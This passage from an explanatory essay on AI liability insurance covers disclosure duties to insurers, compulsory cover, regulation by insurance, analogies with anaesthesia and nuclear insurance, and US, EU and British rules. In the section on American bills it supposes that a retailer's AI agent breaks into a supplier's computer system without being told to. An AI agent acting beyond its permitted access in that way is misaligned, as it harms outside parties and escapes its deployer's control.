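| Pays in full | £2 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| Reduces the payment to 60% | £1.2 million | £300,000 | £500,000 |
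| Avoids the policy | Nothing | £300,000 | £1.7 million |

If the pharmacy becomes insolvent, British law can transfer its rights under the policy to the family. The family can then claim directly from the insurer, but generally for no more than the pharmacy could have claimed. Motor insurance and some other compulsory schemes protect victims better.

Harsh penalties also give insurers a reason to put off checking. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers like the retailer. Checking each one before the sale, at £2,000 each, would cost £2 million. Investigating only the 40 large claims, at £10,000 each, would cost £400,000, and every serious mistake the insurer found in a disclosure could save it up to £2 million. Waiting is much cheaper for the insurer, but by then it is too late to fix the agent or charge the right premium.

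Checks before cover starts are therefore more useful than a harsher penalty, at least where an agent could injure someone. If a £2,000 check had revealed the pharmacy's mistake in January, the pharmacy might have paid another £40,000 in premium, and the family would have received the full £2 million. The small shop's insurer could skip the check, because $50 refunds can't cause that kind of harm.

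Policies can also penalise the deployer without reducing what the victim receives. The insurer would pay an injured person in full, up to the policy limit, and then recover from the pharmacy whatever it could have withheld. In the example, it would pay the family £2 million and seek £800,000 from the pharmacy but get only £300,000, so the insurer, rather than the family, would bear the £500,000 shortfall. Premiums would rise somewhat to cover such losses, and a dishonest deployer with no assets would have less to fear. But insurers would have a much stronger reason to check for mistakes before selling a policy, because finding one afterwards wouldn't let them avoid the claim.

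## Who should impose the duty

Each insurer could use its own policy terms to set and enforce what the retailer must disclose, or market bodies could write one form for all insurers. A legislature could require disclosure to insurers. It could also make companies report AI failures publicly, which would inform insurers without creating any duty towards them.

| Source of the duty | Who it covers | Speed | Enforcement | Cost to a small shop | Effect of competition |
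|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each insurer's own terms | That insurer's customers | Months | Smaller or refused claims | A different form for each insurer | Strict insurers lose customers |
| Standard forms | Customers of insurers that adopt them | Perhaps a year or two | The same | One form | Weaker, but insurers can drop questions |
| Law on disclosure to insurers | Every business that buys cover | Years | Courts | Low with a fixed list, high without one | Little, unless insurers can waive the duty |
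| Public incident reporting | Every business the law names, insured or not | Years for a new law | Fines | Low if minor incidents are exempt | None |

### What each source can achieve

An insurer could ask about refund limits at the retailer's next renewal, and change the question a year later if the answers proved useless. But insurers compete for customers. Suppose one requires a test of 5,000 conversations at 50 cents each, and a rival sells similar cover without a test. The test costs only $2,500, but a retailer that expects to do badly has a good reason to choose the rival. The rival ends up with the worse customers and should eventually lose money on them, but liability claims can take years to arrive, and until then it looks more successful. Cyber insurers mostly gave in to this pressure until ransomware made doing so too expensive.

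Standard forms reduce the pressure, because an insurer loses no customers by asking what everyone else asks. Trout and colleagues want the Lloyd's Market Association and ACORD, a nonprofit that sets standards for insurance forms and data, to produce them. The small shop would benefit too, because its broker could send the same answers to eight insurers. However, a badly written form would repeat its mistakes across the market. In Britain, an insurer can waive disclosure by asking a narrow question, so a form with questions only about an agent's purpose could leave every insurer in the market without the facts about the agent's permissions.

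Neither body can force insurers to use its forms, but those who run and regulate insurance markets have more power. In 2019 Lloyd's told the insurers in its market to make clear in every policy whether it covered cyber losses, and phased the rule in from January 2020. Trout and colleagues suggest that the Council of Lloyd's or the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British insurers, set a date for ending silent AI cover. An insurer that has to decide whether to cover AI has good reason to ask about it, although it could comply by excluding AI without asking anything.

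Legislation can bind a whole market, but it is slow. The British Law Commissions began reviewing insurance contract law in 2006, and the Insurance Act 2015 came into force ten years later. A law that listed the AI facts to disclose might be out of date before it took effect, so a legislature would do better to set the duty and let a regulator update the list. For small shops, the most useful rule would be that careful and honest answers to the official questions are enough. Britain made roughly that change for consumers in 2012, but a corner shop still has the same duty to volunteer material facts as a multinational.

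Public reporting could start with severe incidents. American listed companies must already disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding it is material, and Trout and colleagues recommend a similar rule for AI. They also want the standards agency NIST to run a voluntary, anonymised database like NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't punish an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. An AI database could collect near misses that no company would publish, such as the $8,000 refund that a reviewer stopped at the last moment.

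Insurers would need usage figures to interpret the reports. Suppose the database holds 200 reports about a popular model with 100,000 business customers, and 50 about a specialist model with 5,000. The specialist model has fewer reports but five times the rate per customer (1% against 0.2%). Insurers also couldn't learn from a public database what the retailer's own agent can do. They can use public reports to work out which questions to ask, but the retailer still has to answer them.

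### Deployers without insurance

A duty owed only to insurers has no effect on a company that buys no insurance, and little effect on one whose policies exclude AI, because an insurer that won't pay for an agent's mistakes has little reason to ask about them. The deployers with the most to hide can therefore avoid the duty by going without cover.

Compulsory insurance would close that gap, and it could also make some deployers more careful. Suppose the online pharmacy has £300,000 and no insurance, and there is a 2% chance each year that its agent's advice causes a £2 million injury. For £10,000 a year, a pharmacist could review the advice and halve that chance. The review would save injured families an expected £20,000 a year (1% of £2 million). But the pharmacy can't lose more than it has, so it would save only £3,000 (1% of £300,000) and has no financial reason to pay for the review. Economists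 call such a company "judgment-proof".

If the law required £2 million of cover and the premium reflected the risk, the review would reduce the premium by about £20,000, so the pharmacy would pay for the review. If the insurer knew nothing about the review and charged the same premium either way, the pharmacy would save nothing, not even the £3,000. Compulsory insurance without good disclosure would therefore compensate families but leave the pharmacy with less reason to be careful than before.

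British employers must already carry at least £5 million of insurance against injury to their workers, and can be fined up to £2,500 for each day without it. The insurer can't refuse to compensate an injured worker because the employer failed to keep specified records or give the insurer information from them, but it can make the employer repay the money. A law on AI insurance could protect the pharmacy's victims in the same way.

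Such a law should not cover every deployer. When the retailer's agent pays a false refund, the retailer loses its own money and can decide for itself whether to insure against that loss. The case for compulsion is much stronger where an agent could badly hurt someone who had no say in how the company set the agent up.

### Objections to compulsory insurance

Insurers may refuse to sell the cover that the law requires. In England, solicitors can't practise without professional indemnity insurance. Until 2013, law firms that no insurer would accept could buy cover from an Assigned Risks Pool, whose losses insurers helped to pay. Since the pool closed, a firm that can't renew its policy gets 30 days to find another insurer and a further 60 days to shut down.

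Without a similar pool for AI, compulsory insurance would become a ban whenever insurers were too worried to offer cover. But a pool could also let the riskiest companies continue partly at other people's expense. A temporary pool with high prices and strict safeguards seems a fair compromise. The required amount of cover also matters, because specialist AI products offer only up to $50 million per customer and nobody could comply with a law that demanded $1 billion. The pharmacy could plausibly buy £2 million of cover.

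Compulsory liability insurance also achieves little unless someone is liable. If a court decides that the pharmacy wasn't at fault, its liability insurer owes the injured child nothing, however much cover the law required. American politicians are still arguing about who should pay. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that the Trump administration has embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, and expects conflicts over who will pay. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. If Congress moves liability from deployers to developers, some of the most useful disclosures will be those that developers make to their own insurers.

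A third objection is that compulsory insurance would give insurers power over who may operate. A public regulator usually has to give reasons for refusing a licence, and the company can appeal, but an insurer can simply decline to quote. It might also insist that a company buy a safety certificate from a tester in which the insurer has a stake. If two reinsurers back most AI policies, they could decide whether any pharmacy may run a medical chatbot. A law that makes insurance compulsory should at least require insurers to give written reasons for a refusal and to accept a safety certificate from any competent tester.

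### Do insurers regulate well?

Legal scholars disagree about whether insurers would use that power to make anyone safer. *Outsourcing Regulation* (Ben-Shahar and Logue, 2012) argues that they would. As *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) explains, the 2012 paper compares insurers to regulators because both must work out how likely various harms are and which precautions are worth taking. An insurer also loses money if it gets this wrong. It can charge careless customers more, monitor them, refuse to cover them or fund research into safer methods.

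Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). They accept that insurers sometimes reduce harm but doubt that this is common. Trout lists failures that sceptics point to: insurers underprice risks to win market share, don't coordinate with one another, and have even encouraged customers to tick boxes or hide information to avoid liability. Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff later used the history of cyber insurance to make a similar argument about AI.

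Both sides can cite real examples, so Trout asks when each outcome is likely. He compares the harm that insurers prevent with the extra harm from moral hazard. Suppose the retailer stops reviewing refunds once it has insurance, which adds $80,000 a year to its expected losses. If the insurer requires a daily refund limit that cuts the retailer's expected losses by $100,000 a year, insurance reduces the harm by $20,000 overall. If the limit cuts them by only $50,000, insurance increases the harm by $30,000.

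Trout concludes that insurers add much less where the risks are small or the victims are the company's own customers, because customers can punish a careless company by leaving. Insurers can add more where a catastrophe would hurt outsiders. He therefore wants narrow compulsory insurance for a few major AI developers. It would cover catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, and developers could not meet the requirement just by insuring themselves through a captive insurer. Ideally, one specialised mutual would insure them all. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) also proposes a mutual, which would enforce standards, review its members' incidents and pool their safety research. Trout and Dattani both work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, though Trout notes that the company didn't fund his article.

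A single insurer would avoid the problem that weakened disclosure in cyber insurance, because it couldn't lose customers to a more lenient rival. But a developer it refused would have nowhere else to go. The plan also offers little support for compelling ordinary deployers, because false refunds are the kind of small, routine risk where Trout expects insurers to add least. The pharmacy is a harder case because its customers can't easily judge the agent's advice until it has hurt someone. Although the victims are mostly those customers or their children, competition protects them less than it protects someone buying shoes.

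Schwarcz and Wolff would rather have the law require public reports. They contrast two California bills. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have made developers liable for some harms, but a year later he signed SB 53, which relies on reporting instead. Reports have a clear advantage over insurance because researchers, customers and regulators can use them even if insurers do nothing. But reports don't compensate anyone, and a company can publish an alarming one without fixing the problem.

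The two sides disagree less about disclosure itself. Trout and his co-authors also support compulsory reports of severe incidents, although they trust insurers much more than Schwarcz and Wolff do. Public reporting therefore looks like a safe choice whichever side is right about insurers.

### Anaesthetists' pooled claims

The Closed Claims Project is the best-known case of insurers' records helping to make a profession safer. The American Society of Anesthesiologists started it in 1985. Insurers opened their files on closed malpractice claims, and practising anaesthetists used a standard form to record what had gone wrong. An individual insurer might see only a handful of similar deaths, too few to reveal a pattern.

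The pooled files did reveal one. Robert Caplan and colleagues analysed 1,541 claims in *Adverse Respiratory Events in Anesthesia* (1990) and found that breathing problems caused 34% of them. Of those cases, 85% ended in death or brain damage. In many, the staff hadn't noticed in time that the patient was getting too little oxygen. Two monitors could have warned them: a pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, and a capnograph, which measures the carbon dioxide a patient breathes out. Insurers rewarded safer practice with the 15% to 25% premium cuts mentioned earlier, and anaesthetic deaths reportedly fell tenfold.

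Whether the project caused the fall is much less certain. The monitors became widely available during the 1980s, when drugs and training were also improving. The society adopted minimum monitoring standards in 1986, before the project had published most of its findings. Some of the strongest doubts come from the project's own researchers. In *Trends in Anesthesia-Related Death and Brain Damage* (2006), Frederick Cheney and colleagues found that death and brain damage made up a shrinking share of claims between 1975 and 2000, but that the decline seemed unrelated to the growing use of the two monitors.

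Even the size of the fall is disputed. Robert Lagasse estimated in *Anesthesia Safety: Model or Myth?* (2002) that about 1 patient in 13,000 died from causes related to anaesthesia, and that the rate had been stable for a decade. Studies define such deaths differently, which partly explains why his figure is so much higher than the usual estimate of 1 in 100,000.

The anaesthesia claims project is still a good model for finding out what goes wrong. Like anaesthetists, thousands of AI deployers do similar work and make similar mistakes. But a malpractice claim can take years to close, and by then an AI model may no longer be in use, so AI insurers would have to pool incidents as customers report them, along with the model version and the number of conversations. Reviewers of anaesthesia claims could see how patients died, but they couldn't calculate how often because the claims didn't show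 how many anaesthetics were given in total.

### Nuclear inspections and mutual insurance

American nuclear operators have had to carry liability insurance since Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Since 2024, each large plant has needed $500 million of private cover. If an accident costs more, all the operators share the excess, up to about $166 million for each reactor. Across about 95 reactors, that adds almost $16 billion of cover. Every operator therefore has a financial interest in how safely the others run their plants.

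That worry leads to inspections, which produce information. Engineers working for American Nuclear Insurers, the pool of insurers that sells the liability cover, visit plants, and their reports affect premiums. Operators also own a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which pays for damage to plants and for long shutdowns. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. It inspects and grades each plant roughly every two years, and the mutual considers the grades when setting premiums. These inspectors walk around the plant and know what a good one looks like, so an operator can't satisfy them just by completing a checklist.

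American reactors became far more dependable, going from about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 to about 90% in 2002. Higher output is only indirect evidence of safety, but a plant can't run that steadily if it keeps having emergency shutdowns.

Insurers deserve only part of the credit. After Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its rules on equipment and training, and it keeps its own inspectors at every plant. Some states deregulated electricity, so owners could earn more by keeping reactors running. Several of the weakest plants closed, which raised the average without improving any other plant. The institute that grades the plants is not an insurer, and its inspections might have worked without any link to premiums, though operators would have had less reason to care about the grades.

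The absence of another American meltdown is weaker evidence than it sounds. About 100 reactors have run for some 45 years since 1980, or about 4,500 reactor-years. At 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as one meltdown per 1,500 reactor-years, or about one every 16 years with the current number of reactors.

The nuclear model suits AI developers better than deployers. There are only a few leading developers, and each could cause an enormous loss. Thousands of retailers could not inspect each other's AI refund agents at a reasonable cost, and few would agree to pay for a stranger's mistakes.

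### American bills and state laws

Members of Congress had three major proposals on advanced AI before them in early December 2026, none of which was law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them and lists no requirement to buy insurance or disclose anything to insurers. The comparison is short and could omit a minor clause, but insurance is clearly not a main part of any of the bills. Under each bill, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee evaluations of advanced models and could block dangerous ones.

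| Proposal | Main requirements | Nearest thing to disclosure for insurers |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | Model cards, audits and incident reports, in the July version |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before a developer releases an advanced model | The approval itself, based on independent checks |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government testers inside developers, and binding safety standards | Incident reports, plus liability that developers may want to insure |

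The July version of the FRONTIER Act also based its requirements on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). If developers had to publish model cards or audit summaries, insurers could use them as they can use system cards today. Incident reports would help only if the regulator shared them.

The SAFE AI Act draft would affect insurance most. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If the retailer's agent broke into a supplier's computer system without being told to, the supplier might sue the developer, and the retailer's insurer might have less to pay. Developers would also have more reason to buy insurance, and would have to answer underwriters' questions to get it. The sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline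 For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), promises incident reporting, greater transparency and civil penalties but does not mention insurance. Most of the measures would take effect 18 months after passage, so a law passed in July 2027 would do little for insurers before 2029.

State laws are also aimed at developers. Illinois has joined California and New York in passing rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for advanced models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The disclosures required by these laws and bills would give the retailer's insurer some information about the model, but none about the retailer's refund limits or staff reviews.

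Insurers may get useful safety information sooner through the White House. Hashim and colleagues report that its "SI Force" has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Insurers could ask developers for the auditors' conclusions, though Hashim and colleagues don't mention any duty to share them.

### European and British rules

The EU AI Act doesn't require deployers to buy insurance or inform insurers. Its nearest provision on insurance, Article 31, requires the bodies that certify high-risk systems to take out liability insurance, unless a government takes on their liability. Its nearest provision on disclosure, Article 26, requires a company that uses a high-risk system to tell the supplier and the authorities if it discovers a serious incident. The supplier then generally has up to 15 days to report it under Article 73. Both reporting duties will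 matter mainly once the postponed rules on high-risk systems apply. Insurers could learn a lot from these reports if regulators published anonymised versions.

In 2020 the European Parliament proposed requiring operators of high-risk AI, including many deployers, to carry liability insurance, with compensation of up to €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for damage to property. The European Commission left this requirement out of the AI liability law it proposed in 2022, saying it would consider the need for compulsory insurance later. It withdrew the proposed law in 2025.

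A broader law on defective products does apply to AI software sold after 9 December 2026. It lets a court order a manufacturer to disclose evidence to an injured person who has a plausible claim. That gives the manufacturer's insurer a reason to ask in advance what the evidence would show.

Britain already has compulsory insurance for one kind of AI, the self-driving car. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victims and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, including the manufacturer. The insurer can also recover from an owner who failed to install a software update that they knew, or should have known, was critical to safety.

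The Act gives drivers one specific duty about software rather than a general duty to manage it well, and victims still get compensation if a driver breaks it. Parliament could apply the same approach to the online pharmacy, for example by requiring it to tell its insurer before its agent starts advising on doses. The pharmacy would be harder to police than a driver, because motor insurers rely on a public register of vehicles and there is no public register of companies whose agents give medical advice.
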